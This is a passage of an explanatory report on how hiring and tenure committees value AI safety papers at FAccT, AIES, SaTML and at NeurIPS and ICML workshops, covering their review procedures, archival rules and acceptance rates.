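# How hiring and tenure committees value safety conferences and machine learning workshops

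## How conference papers, workshop papers and preprints differ

AI safety researchers publish in several kinds of venue, and universities treat them differently. The best known are the main tracks of three large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A main track selects full papers by competitive peer review and publishes them as the conference's official record. Safety papers also appear at three smaller conferences: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; AIES, on AI, ethics and society; and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Others are presented at workshops, which are one-day meetings on a narrower theme that run alongside a conference and have their own organisers. Many papers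 are also preprints, which researchers post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before peer review or without it.

Career weight is how much a paper in a given venue improves its author's chance of getting a job, a promotion or tenure. Tenure is a permanent university post, usually decided on by colleagues, administrators and outside referees after about six years. There is little direct evidence about the career weight of safety papers, and some of the confusion comes from the terms used on CVs.

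AI safety here means research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), tests for dangerous abilities, resistance to attack and misuse, and work on governance. Some researchers also count fairness, privacy and everyday computer security as safety, while others reserve the word for harms from highly capable systems. Conferences group these subjects differently too. ICML's 2026 call for papers puts fairness, privacy, robustness and safety under a single topic, "trustworthy machine learning", whereas the NeurIPS code of ethics (2026) has separate entries for safety, security and discrimination. That code concerns the harm a paper might do, so it is only a rough guide to how NeurIPS reviewers sort research. ICML's workshop chairs give "AI Safety" as an example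 of a topic too broad to make a workshop proposal stand out. The definition changes any count of safety papers, because FAccT and SaTML are core safety venues under a broad definition but related venues that take some safety work under a narrow one.

### Conferences in place of journals

In much of computer science, the conference paper is the finished product, whereas most sciences use conferences to discuss work that will later appear in a journal. The classic defence of this practice is the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman. They argued that, for experimental work, the leading conferences were generally more selective than the leading journals, collected four or five reviews per paper rather than two or three, and published papers in about seven months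 rather than one to two years. Conferences also let researchers present their work to their peers. They acknowledged that conference papers suffer from tight page limits and little time for polish, and that theorists often still wrote full journal versions of theirs.

Those figures come from a 1994 National Academy report, so they describe a much smaller field. The association's current guidance, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), still describes conferences as the preferred outlet in many subfields, with review as demanding as a good journal's, though it adds that organisers now struggle to recruit reviewers with the right expertise. It also repeats word for word a 1999 warning that the quality of a venue is "useful, but not definitive" as a sign of a paper's impact. Some papers are stronger or weaker than their venues suggest.

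Acceptance to a conference's main track takes months of review and discussion. Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2026 had nine pages for the main text and had to remove anything that identified them, because review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. Authors can respond to the reviews in writing but cannot upload a revised paper. The reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, the researcher who oversees its review, and the area chair makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and it can revoke an acceptance if no author registers and presents the work.

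ICLR does more of its reviewing in public. For its 2027 conference, ICLR took papers until September 16, 2026, posted the reviews publicly on October 29, let authors revise until November 11, and set December 9 for decisions, twelve weeks after the deadline. ICML allowed eight pages in 2026 and changed its policy so that an accepted paper could stay in the proceedings even if its authors skipped the meeting. One of the 1999 arguments therefore no longer applies to ICML, since its authors don't have to present to an audience. All three conferences reject most submissions, which is a large part of why committees value an acceptance.

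### Archival and non-archival

An archival paper enters a permanent official record, such as a conference's proceedings, and its authors normally cannot publish it again elsewhere. A non-archival paper is presented but not formally published, and its authors may still send the full paper to a conference or journal.

A paper is archival if a venue has taken it into its proceedings. The term misleads people because a preprint can stay on arXiv indefinitely without being archival. ICLR keeps rejected submissions and their reviews public, but treats the submissions as non-archival so that authors can submit them elsewhere. The organisers of IISWC, a symposium on computer workloads, judge whether a workshop paper is archival by whether the proceedings went into an archive such as the digital library of the ACM or the IEEE, the two big professional societies. A preprint does count as much as a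 published paper in deciding who was first. NeurIPS reviewers apply the same rule to arXiv papers as to published ones when they decide what a submission must compare itself with.

The same project can appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. Suppose a doctoral student has a new method for reading what a language model represents internally. The dates in this example come from ICLR's guidelines and from *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the organisers' announcement of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers this kind of research.

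1. In early May 2026 the student posts a preprint on arXiv and, by May 8, sends a version to the workshop.
2. The workshop's organisers accept it on June 12, and the student shows a poster in Seoul in July. No proceedings follow.
3. Over the summer the student adds experiments, and by September 16 submits a nine-page paper to ICLR. ICLR permits this, because neither arXiv nor a workshop without proceedings counts as earlier publication.
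4. If the reviewers like the paper, ICLR accepts it on December 9 and collects the final version in February 2027.

The student's CV then lists a preprint, an ICML 2026 workshop paper and an ICLR 2027 paper. All three present the same method, somewhat better tested in the last version, but someone who counts lines will credit the student with three papers. The titles may even differ, since authors can rename a paper as it develops (NeurIPS allows title edits after acceptance). If ICLR rejects the paper, the preprint and workshop paper stay on the CV, and a reader cannot tell whether the work is unfinished, waiting for a decision or unable to get through review.

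A paper can also be accepted at a main conference before it appears at a workshop. The organisers of this workshop welcomed papers already accepted at the ICML main conference, as well as papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work, so a workshop entry on a CV sometimes refers to a paper that has passed main-track review. NeurIPS discourages this practice, and *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, tells organisers to keep main-conference papers out of their programmes.

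People also cite different versions of the same paper. A preprint can have more citations and downloads than the reviewed paper that replaces it. Amato and colleagues ask authors and reviewers to cross-reference the two and direct people to the final one.

### Workshops with proceedings

In machine learning, a workshop is usually an informal event with quick, light review. In 2026, NeurIPS suggested a workshop submission deadline of August 29 and required decisions by September 29, which left about a month for review. None of its workshop papers appear in proceedings, and ICLR's guidelines define workshops as venues without published proceedings.

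In computational linguistics, the study of human language by computer, a workshop is more like a small conference. The joint call for workshops at the field's 2027 conferences, which appears in NAACL's *Workshop Proposals*, makes organisers responsible for producing proceedings. If they miss the deadline, their workshop is left out of the unified proceedings and the author indexes. Workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, are "traditionally archival", according to the *Submission Policy* of one of them, the MML Workshop. Its organisers had to add a separate track for authors who wanted to remain free to publish their work elsewhere.

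The NeurIPS and ACL communities want different things from workshops. Zamzmi and colleagues describe a place to discuss work in progress and build a community. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) lists workshops among ACL's publication venues and describes a common path from early ideas in a workshop, to a fuller conference paper, to a journal article, with each version citing the ones before it. The number of reviews does not explain the contrast, at least on paper, because both calls use almost identical wording to ask organisers to find enough reviewers for three reviews per paper, with nobody reviewing more than three papers.

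ACL's *Double Submission Policy for Conferences* allows a conference paper to extend an earlier workshop paper. TACL, the field's journal, is stricter. Since its 2018 notice *Self-declared archival workshops/tracks now considered archival*, authors cannot resubmit papers from ACL workshops that call themselves archival. Practice can vary even within one event, as at ACL's 2026 *Student Research Workshop*, where each author chose whether the paper would be archival.

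An evaluator trained in computational linguistics may read "ICML workshop" on a student's CV as a small refereed publication when it was a poster, or assume that the student can no longer publish the result in full. Machine learning researchers can make the opposite mistake with a computational linguist's CV and dismiss a workshop paper that is a permanent, indexed publication.

### Who reads the papers

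How much a publication helps a researcher's career also depends on which decision a university is making. Different people review the researcher's record for each one, and some of them never read the papers.

Shortlisting is the crudest step in faculty hiring. Michigan's computer science division received 591 applications in 2023–24 and interviewed 38 people, according to CS Guides' *Miscellaneous*. Nobody can read that many research records carefully. Crystal Lee, who has sat on hiring committees in industry, calculates that a thousand candidates with three one-page recommendation letters each would produce three thousand pages of letters alone. Georgia Tech (2024) advises search committees to require letters for entry-level jobs only from applicants who reach the long list or a campus visit, so the first cut depends on the CV and the candidate's own statements.

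Welsh (2012), who served on Harvard's computer science hiring committee in 2008, thought the publication record was probably the strongest indicator at this stage. Welsh meant papers in highly competitive conferences, and gave workshop papers a little weight at most. This is one person's old account of one department, but it is plausible, because someone with a few minutes per file will see the names of venues and not much else.

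Some faculty who read an application may already know the candidate's work. USC Viterbi's *Faculty Search Committee Review* includes a sample message that invites computer science faculty to view and comment on applications. Princeton University's *Advice for Landing a Faculty Position* tells students to find a "home community", in practice a set of related conferences, because faculty in that community can push for the hire. A safety researcher who publishes across NeurIPS workshops, FAccT and SaTML may have no obvious home community, and so no one among the faculty reviewing the application who can say which of those papers were good.

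The department votes on a hire after the candidate has visited for a day or two and given a talk on their research. By then it has letters (about three, if it follows Amato and colleagues), and a few of its faculty have probably read a paper or two. Welsh held that credentials such as the candidate's graduate school matter for getting the interview but hardly at all afterwards. Venue names probably become less important then too, though not to the same extent, because a publication list is also evidence about future output.

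For annual review, a chair or a few colleagues in the department usually go over the year's activities to settle raises and give early warnings. They seldom ask anyone outside, so they again rely heavily on venue names. Reappointment after three years is more thorough. The University of Rochester's *3rd Year Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion Guidelines* do not require external letters for it, but otherwise call for the same materials as a tenure case, including a CV that gives the type of each publication.

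Tenure reviews include external letters, which are confidential assessments by senior researchers at other institutions. These researchers are the people most likely to judge the papers themselves. Under Case Western Reserve University's *Instructions for Senior Level Promotion or Tenure 2020* (2020), the dean picks the letter writers from names that the candidate and the department chair suggest, and the candidate does not learn who wrote the letters. The University of Memphis asks for outside opinions on a computer scientist that cover the originality, depth, importance and impact of the research, and compare the candidate with others of similar experience. Amato and colleagues recommend four or five letters for a promotion, and they recommend that departments send the writers a few representative papers to assess, so that the writers don't just count all the publications.

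The file then goes up through the university. At Colorado State University, it goes from the promotion and tenure committee to the department head, the dean and then the provost's office (*Administrator and Committee Guide for Tenure and Promotion Application*, 2025). Marquette University also has a university-wide committee (2024). Many people at these levels work in other fields, including some where candidates for tenure are expected to have published a book (the Computing Research Association gives philosophy as an example). Few will read a machine learning paper, so they depend on the letters and on what the department tells them. The computing school at William & Mary requires a department report of up to eight pages, which must give context and the committee's independent assessment of the candidate, not just summarise the candidate's statement or the outside letters. Swarthmore College's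 computer science department sends the college's tenure committee an article from the Computing Research Association to help its members evaluate a computer scientist's work (*CS Department Tenure Guidelines*).

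## FAccT, AIES and SaTML in their own records

A department that has to explain a FAccT or SaTML paper to a dean will probably start with the conference's published call for papers, review rules and number of accepted papers. These records are good evidence of how a paper was selected but much poorer evidence of prestige, and the acceptance rate, the number people quote most often, is easy to misread.

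The table compares recent totals for FAccT and AIES with approximate 2025 totals for the main tracks of the three large machine learning conferences.

| Conference | Year | Full papers submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| FAccT | 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| FAccT | 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |
| AIES | 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% |
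| AIES | 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | about 21,600 | about 5,300 | about 25% |
| ICML | 2025 | about 12,100 | about 3,300 | about 27% |
| ICLR | 2025 | about 11,600 | about 3,700 | about 32% |

The FAccT totals come from FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026), two reports by the program chairs, the researchers who run the review. The AIES totals come from AIES (2025), that year's programme guide. SaTML is missing because its calls for papers include neither number.

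FAccT calculates its acceptance rate from every full paper it receives, including 52 in 2026 that broke rules on things like length and anonymity and were never sent to reviewers. AIES left such papers out of its 2025 total. If FAccT did the same, its 2026 rate would be 34.8%. The difference is small, and with either method both of these smaller conferences reject roughly the same share of papers as the big three. In 2025 FAccT and ICML had almost the same acceptance rate, although ICML accepted about fifteen times as many papers.

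### FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) first met in 2018. ACM sponsors it and publishes its proceedings. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) traces the conference's field to concern about the growing use of machine learning in decisions with serious social consequences.

FAccT's 2026 call for papers invites research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing" from any field, and mentions legal, philosophical and sociological work alongside algorithms and statistics. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, the largest group, 115 papers, focused mainly on evaluation, such as auditing a deployed system or criticising a way of testing one. Another 78 were about people's experiences with computer systems, 40 about power and institutional practice, 32 about building systems, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about moral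 and philosophical foundations.

Some safety research falls outside FAccT's scope. Its call for papers lists adversarial testing, value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, but excludes work that is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" or doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing. A study of how a chatbot already in use gives dangerous advice would fit, but a mathematical paper on how a future system might deceive its overseers probably wouldn't.

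Up to the first decision, FAccT reviews papers much as the large conferences do. Each paper has three reviewers and an area chair, and authors can reply to the reviews. The area chair's recommendation then led straight to acceptance or rejection until 2026, when FAccT added a third outcome, revise and resubmit, which is common at journals.

The chairs gave two reasons when they announced the change. Some authors had told FAccT that they had no real chance to answer their reviewers, so papers that could have made a strong contribution were rejected. The chairs also cited data from other ACM conferences suggesting that written replies seldom change reviewers' minds. They thought authors would be more convincing if they revised the paper than if they promised to. They considered this especially important at an interdisciplinary conference, where reviewers and authors from different fields had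 sometimes misunderstood each other.

Two-thirds of the papers at FAccT in 2026 got in through the new revision round. Of the 933 papers that went to reviewers, FAccT accepted 109 at the first decision, or 11% of submissions, and sent 304 back for revision. Authors had about three and a half weeks to revise, and could use an extra page and attach a letter explaining their changes. The same review team then judged the new versions, and 216 were accepted.

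The cause of the rise to 33% is unclear. The 2026 chairs credited both the quality of the submissions and the revision round. The 2025 chairs had also credited quality for the smaller rise from 24.1% to 26.8%, before any revision round existed. Both explanations are plausible, but the chairs were explaining their own decisions, and nobody measured the quality of submissions independently. Standards could also have fallen, but a committee cannot infer that from the rise from 24.1% to 33% alone, because FAccT changed the procedure in between. The chairs also insisted that a revision was not a conditional acceptance, and some authors made every change the reviewers had asked for and were still rejected.

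The chairs openly report problems that acceptance rates don't show. Submissions rose by a fifth in 2026, but the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640. The chairs wrote that some reviews lacked enough detail to help either the authors or the area chairs, and that a few reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, so emergency reviewers had to take over their papers. More reassuringly, in 2025 at least one program chair closely read the reviews and discussion for each of the 150 papers on which reviewers could not agree.

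One of the 2025 program chairs' stated goals was to keep FAccT's position as a "top-tier publication venue". Program chairs can be expected to describe their own conference this way, so the statement is evidence of the conference's aims, not of how a machine learning hiring committee regards it.

Laufer and colleagues sorted 224 papers from FAccT's early proceedings (2018 to 2021) by hand according to topic and method. They checked the result with software that groups papers by the words they tend to share, and with a map of which papers cited which. They also emailed a questionnaire to 918 people who had written papers, reviewed or organised for FAccT.

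A study of FAccT found that machine learning, particularly mathematical work on fairness, took up an outsized share of the conference and crowded out broader questions of AI policy and governance. Respondents generally thought that FAccT research had affected the world less than they expected, though the study found that the conference had exposed people to ideas from other disciplines. Respondents also complained about peer review, a lack of inclusivity and close ties to industry.

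The survey is weak evidence. Only 60 people replied, a response rate of 6.5%, and they were self-selected. Three-quarters had a background in science or engineering, and none called themselves conservative or libertarian. The mailing list also left out authors whose papers FAccT had rejected, who might have had the most to say about peer review. The analysis of the papers doesn't have these problems. Its finding about governance may still hold to some extent, since law and policy was the main focus of fewer than one in ten papers in 2026, though the comparison is loose because FAccT's categories differ from those Laufer and colleagues used. The study offers little evidence about how a FAccT paper affects its author's career, because its questions were about the research and its effects.

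### AIES

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in 2018, as a small gathering attached to the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI runs it with ACM's special interest group on AI. The purpose of AIES, according to its 2025 program guide, is to create and sustain "a multidisciplinary community of scholars" who study the effects of AI on people and societies. Each year's program chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy.

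For several years the conference hardly grew. It received between 211 and 278 submissions a year from 2019 to 2023. The number then nearly doubled to 468 in 2024 and reached 748 in 2025. The acceptance rate has moved around without any clear trend, from a high of 38.1% in 2021 to a low of 28.7% in 2023. (The guide gives two different counts of accepted papers for 2018, 57 and 61, but neither would change this range.)

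The co-chairs of AIES 2025 described their selection as "the most competitive selection procedure to date". The conference had more papers competing than ever before, but it accepted a smaller share of submissions in 2023. The 2025 acceptance rate happens to be exactly the same as in 2019, about 32%. AIES accepted 70 of 220 papers that year, when few people outside the field had heard of it. If the conference's reputation changed in those six years, the change isn't visible in its acceptance rate.

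AIES is more open than FAccT to research on advanced AI. Its call for papers (*9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026) lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" as a topic. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The call has no rule against hypothetical concerns, though it especially encourages work grounded in real deployments. The 2026 proceedings cover a wide mix of topics. One issue contains both an expert interview study on governing AI through evaluations, by Lily Stelling, Jacob Charnock and colleagues, and a paper on AI and the homogenisation of music (AAAI, 2026). Benjamin Lange's paper on alignment and fiduciary obligation appeared in the same issue as a study of Go commentary in Korea (AAAI, 2026). AAAI's volumes list papers but not the number submitted, so the latest available acceptance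 rate is from 2025.

Review at AIES is double-blind, and papers may be up to ten pages long. In 2025 the committee had 648 ordinary members and 42 senior ones. AIES presented some papers as talks and others as posters, and the program chairs stated that neither format was more prestigious, because they had assigned papers to sessions to make the program coherent. An evaluator used to NeurIPS, where only a small share of accepted papers are selected for talks as a distinction, could easily overrate an AIES talk or underrate an AIES poster on a CV.

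The conference has also changed publisher. The archive menu on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) page links to ACM's digital library for the proceedings up to 2022 and to AAAI's site for 2024 and 2025. AAAI's *Archives* confirm that The AAAI Press published both later sets. The change shouldn't affect anyone's view of the research, since both publishers are established professional societies. But an encyclopedia entry for the *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* still names ACM as the publisher, and an evaluator who looks only in ACM's library will miss every AIES paper since 2024.

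AAAI now describes AIES as one of its flagship conferences. On the registration page for the 2026 meeting, AAAI (2026) calls it "the premier venue" for research on the ethical consequences of AI. Laufer and colleagues call FAccT "the flagship venue" for much the same community. An evaluator can learn little from either phrase, except perhaps that the two conferences compete for some of the same papers.

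### SaTML

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning is the youngest of the three. It held its third meeting in Copenhagen in April 2025 and its fourth in Munich in March 2026. IEEE sponsors it and publishes the proceedings.

The call for papers for IEEE SaTML's 2025 meeting, the *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists three aims: to improve understanding of vulnerabilities in machine learning, to explore how robust learning systems are, and to help build "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy machine learning. The third aim comes closest to a reason for holding a separate conference. Researchers who attack and defend machine learning systems come from both computer security and machine learning, which have different conferences and reviewing habits. The call doesn't describe this background, but the aim of unifying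 the community suggests that the organisers thought the work was too scattered.

The kinds of paper that SaTML accepts also draw on both security and machine learning. Besides ordinary research papers, it takes position papers, which argue for a view, and "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organise what a research area has learned or test its long-held beliefs. Security conferences have published systematization papers for years. These papers can be very useful to other researchers, but a machine learning evaluator who looks for a new method in every paper may not know how to judge them.

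SaTML covers much more than AI safety in the narrow sense. IEEE SaTML's *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* invites papers on attacks, defences, verification, privacy, fairness and interpretability. Some of the papers are ordinary computer security. For example, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), an announcement by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, includes a paper by Theo Chow, Mario D'Onghia and colleagues on why evaluations of Android malware detectors are unreliable. The paper is clearly about trustworthy machine learning, but few alignment researchers would list it as AI safety.

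SaTML's review has more stages than NeurIPS's. Each paper first gets two reviews, and the chairs reject it at that point if they see no way for it to be accepted. The remaining papers enter a discussion phase in which authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages. Authors can answer questions and can also change the paper, which NeurIPS doesn't allow during review. The reviewers then accept the paper, reject it, or offer a major revision.

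Only a limited number of papers get that last offer. Their authors receive a detailed summary of what reviewers expect and must explain in an appendix how they met each request. The same reviewers then accept or reject the new version. Accepted papers may also need smaller changes, and a committee member called a "shepherd" checks that the authors make them.

SaTML also requires authors who submit a paper that another conference has rejected to attach the most recent set of reviews, unedited except for anonymisation, and describe how they responded. It may reject a paper if the title was changed to hide the paper's history. The rule makes it harder for authors to keep submitting an unimproved paper until they find lenient reviewers, and it gives SaTML's reviewers information that reviewers at most conferences lack.

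The rules in SaTML's call for papers are evidence that it reviews papers carefully, but they don't show how well reviewers follow them. FAccT's chairs admitted that some reviewers had dropped out, and they published how many revised papers were accepted. SaTML's calls contain nothing similar, so an outside evaluator knows how its review should work but not how selective it is.

### Accepted papers that appear only as abstracts

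Promotion in law, philosophy and the social sciences depends on journal articles, law review articles and books, and many journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. An archival paper at FAccT could therefore keep a law professor from publishing the same work where it would count toward promotion.

FAccT and AIES both offer a non-archival option. An author submits a full paper, which goes through the same review as every other submission. If the conference accepts it, the author presents it as usual, but the proceedings include only an abstract.

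FAccT and AIES both say they offer a non-archival option so that authors can later publish in a journal. FAccT states in its call that the option lets authors still submit to "discipline-specific journals or law reviews". AIES offers it for journals that would not consider results already published in preliminary form in proceedings. FAccT's chairs also recommended it to people who want rigorous comments before writing the journal article, and to people who already have an article under review. They also let non-archival papers use legal citation style.

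FAccT authors must choose when they submit and cannot change their minds. According to FAccT's (2026) instructions for final versions, the proceedings then contain the paper's title, author list and abstract, and authors may add a link to the full text on the conference website. For accepted papers, AIES requires a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, and authors must guarantee that the link will work for at least two years. A tenure review can easily come later than that, so an evaluator may find only the abstract and a dead link unless the journal version has appeared.

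SaTML's call for papers has no such option. Most SaTML authors come from fields that treat a conference paper as the final publication, so there is probably less demand for one.

Few people use the non-archival option at FAccT. Of the 218 papers accepted in 2025, 206 appeared in full, 11 (about 5% of those published) appeared only as abstracts, and one was withdrawn. The share of abstracts seems to have been higher in the early years. Among the 224 papers that Laufer and colleagues downloaded for 2018 to 2021, 38 were non-archival abstracts, or 17%. The share may have fallen because researchers outside computer science have become more willing to publish in proceedings, or because computer scientists now make up more of the conference. The counts don't include authors' fields, so they can't be used to test either explanation.

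FAccT somewhat encourages archival publication by noting in its call for papers that computer scientists consider peer-reviewed proceedings "of equivalent rigor as journal publications". This fairly describes the norm in computing, but it won't help a philosopher whose department counts only journals.

The abstract-only option can mislead anyone reading a CV. An ICML workshop poster and an abstract-only FAccT paper are both non-archival, but the workshop paper had a light review, while the FAccT paper competed with every other submission for a place at the conference. An evaluator who discounts everything marked "non-archival" will treat them as equals. Bibliographies don't always help, because they may list only part of a conference. dblp's *AIES 2024* (2024), an entry in a widely used index of computer science papers, puts the main volume under the heading "Full Archival Papers". A scholar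 who took the abstract-only option has to explain it, preferably with one line on the CV stating the type of review.

### What an acceptance rate measures

FAccT and AIES have acceptance rates very similar to those of the large conferences. An acceptance rate depends on which papers people submit as well as on how strict the standard for acceptance is, so similar rates don't show that the conferences are equally prestigious.

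Suppose two conferences each receive 100 papers and accept 25, so both report an acceptance rate of 25%. At the first, 40 of the submissions are good enough for any leading conference, while at the second only 10 are. Even with perfect reviewers, the first has to reject 15 strong papers and the second has to accept 15 weaker ones.

Authors decide where to send a paper partly by guessing where it will get in, so a conference known for being selective can put off weak submissions and end up with a higher acceptance rate than its standards would suggest. A less demanding conference that attracts many beginners can end up with a lower one. Nobody has shown that FAccT, AIES or SaTML is like the less demanding conference, but their acceptance rates alone can't rule it out.

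There is good evidence that AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT and AIES, and traditional computer science conferences have different groups of authors. Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang compared the two by author demographics, paper content and citation patterns. Their abstract, in AIES's *Poster session 4* (2021), reports that the ethics conferences were easy to tell apart from the others and covered topics that the others did not. A paper on the legal duties of AI developers that is accepted at AIES was probably never a candidate for ICML. It was chosen over other papers on law, ethics and society, and a machine learning professor can't judge from the acceptance rate how hard that was.

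Acuna and Liang also found that the ethics conferences had come to cover more varied topics and to have more impact on other computer science conferences. Both findings suggest that the field was gaining standing, but they describe the period up to 2021, when AIES was about a third of its 2025 size. Authors at the ethics conferences were about as senior as those at traditional conferences, so FAccT and AIES were not mainly places for students who could not yet publish elsewhere, at least at that time. White authors were more common at the ethics conferences than at computer science conferences, and Black authors were about equally common at both, which Acuna and Liang described as perhaps contrary to the field's aspirations.

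Resubmission also distorts the figures. If several conferences each accepted a random third of their submissions, and authors kept resubmitting until they succeeded, every paper would eventually get in, after three attempts on average, yet each conference would report rejecting two-thirds of what it received. Real conferences don't choose at random, and some authors give up, but the large machine learning conferences certainly receive many papers that another of them has just rejected, so some of their apparent selectivity comes from counting the same paper several times.

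An evaluator would learn more from where rejected papers go next than from acceptance rates, since authors usually try the venue they value most first. If papers rejected by ICML regularly went to SaTML and hardly any went the other way, that would be fairly strong evidence that researchers value ICML more. SaTML's reviewers see some of these resubmissions, because authors have to attach their old reviews. A yearly count of where those reviews came from would be more useful to a tenure committee than another acceptance rate.

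Neither FAccT nor AIES accepts anywhere near four papers in five, a rate that would make it hard to call acceptance a distinction. FAccT rejected about three-quarters of its submissions in 2025, and each paper had three reviewers. A candidate can cite these facts, which should be enough to show a dean in another field that the paper passed serious review. To persuade a machine learning colleague that it was as hard to publish as an ICML paper, the candidate would need someone who had read papers from both conferences.

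## Safety workshops at NeurIPS and ICML: rules, selection and quality

FAccT, AIES and SaTML each run a single review process, so an evaluator who learns a conference's rules knows how all its papers were accepted. At NeurIPS and ICML, the conference picks the workshops and sets some limits, but each workshop's organisers find their own reviewers and decide how many papers to accept. As a result, NeurIPS 2026 has about a hundred separate review processes for workshop papers.

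### How the conferences choose workshops

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and divided them between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. ICML accepted 44 from 247 proposals, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). It received about 150 proposals the year before.

Workshop proposals compete on their topic, speakers, organisers and plans for discussion, before anyone has submitted a paper. NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each proposal. At ICML the two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, read every proposal themselves. They cut the list to about 70 by removing proposals with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, and then compared the rest topic by topic. They acknowledge that the last cuts partly reflected "our personal taste as scientists". Crowding within a topic also mattered,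 as at least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title and only a handful of those were accepted.

The resulting acceptance rates, about 18% at ICML and 22% at NeurIPS, are for organisers' workshop proposals. They look impressive on a CV, but they don't measure how hard it was to get a paper into one of the workshops.

Workshops also have little time to build a reputation. ICML tells proposers that a proposal for a first or second edition is more likely to succeed than one for a long-running series, because it wants to give new groups a chance. NeurIPS neither favours nor penalises a series. A hiring committee that has known a conference for decades may have no experience with a workshop that has met once.

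NeurIPS has rules against favouritism. Zamzmi and colleagues bar organisers and anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their doctoral students, from submitting papers to the organisers' own workshop. Organisers also can't give talks there, and they shouldn't help assess submissions from their own institution. ICML's call has no such rules for papers and doesn't set a number of reviews per paper.

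### How many of them concern safety

The table counts the workshops by title. The narrow count includes workshops whose titles mention safety, alignment, interpretability or evaluation in some form. The broad count adds workshops on security, privacy, trustworthiness, governance and the reliability of AI agents.

| Conference | Proposals | Workshops accepted | Safety, narrow count | Safety, broad count |
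|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 5 | 10 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 12 | 18 |

Roughly one workshop in eight is about safety on the narrow count, and about one in five on the broad count. Titles are a crude guide to a workshop's subject. The narrow count for NeurIPS includes a workshop on using interpretable models for scientific discovery, which an alignment researcher might not recognise as safety work, but omits one on the security of language models. Neither conference has a workshop called simply "AI safety", perhaps because ICML's chairs consider that topic too broad. Safety researchers submit instead to workshops with names like "Agents in the Wild", "Pluralistic Alignment" and "Can We Trust the Judge?", which few deans will recognise as safety venues.

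### How a workshop reviews a paper

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has published more about its reviewing than most workshops. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithm a neural network has learned.

The first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, in 2024, took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight. Authors submitted by May 29 and heard back by June 23. Review was double-blind, and reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop. They didn't have to read appendices, where machine learning papers often put the details of their experiments. The organisers accepted 93 of 143 submissions (65%), compared with about 27% for the ICML main track in 2025.

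Workshops also often leave out the authors' reply to reviews. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025), also held at ICML, told authors there would be no rebuttal phase. It had a second track for papers already accepted at the main conference and didn't review those papers again, so its programme mixed papers that had passed main-track review with papers that had passed only a short one.

Workshop organisers may also want work that a main track tends to undervalue. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications, critiques, software tools and teaching materials, and welcomed inconclusive results as long as authors were clear about the results' weaknesses. It warned that the workshop would reject papers that played down important limitations. It also asked first authors to volunteer as reviewers, so some reviewers were probably newcomers with their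 own papers under review.

The conferences seem to have loose control over their workshops. ICML's call required every workshop to notify authors by May 15, 2026, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop scheduled its decisions for June 12, four weeks later. Either ICML moved its deadline after publishing the call or it made exceptions.

Acceptance to a workshop usually means that a few people with some knowledge of the subject read the main text within about a month and thought the paper was worth discussing. That standard is reasonable for a meeting about work in progress, but it is a much weaker check than main-track review.

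### From the ML Safety Workshop to 801 submissions

Safety workshops at these conferences used to be much rarer. In 2022 NeurIPS hosted the ML Safety Workshop, which its organisers believed was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, used milder language on the NeurIPS website, where they wrote of "long-term and long-tail safety risks". They divided the field into four areas:

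- robustness, or withstanding attackers and very unusual situations
- monitoring, or detecting undesirable behaviour and unexpected abilities
- alignment, or building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI, for example in cyberdefence

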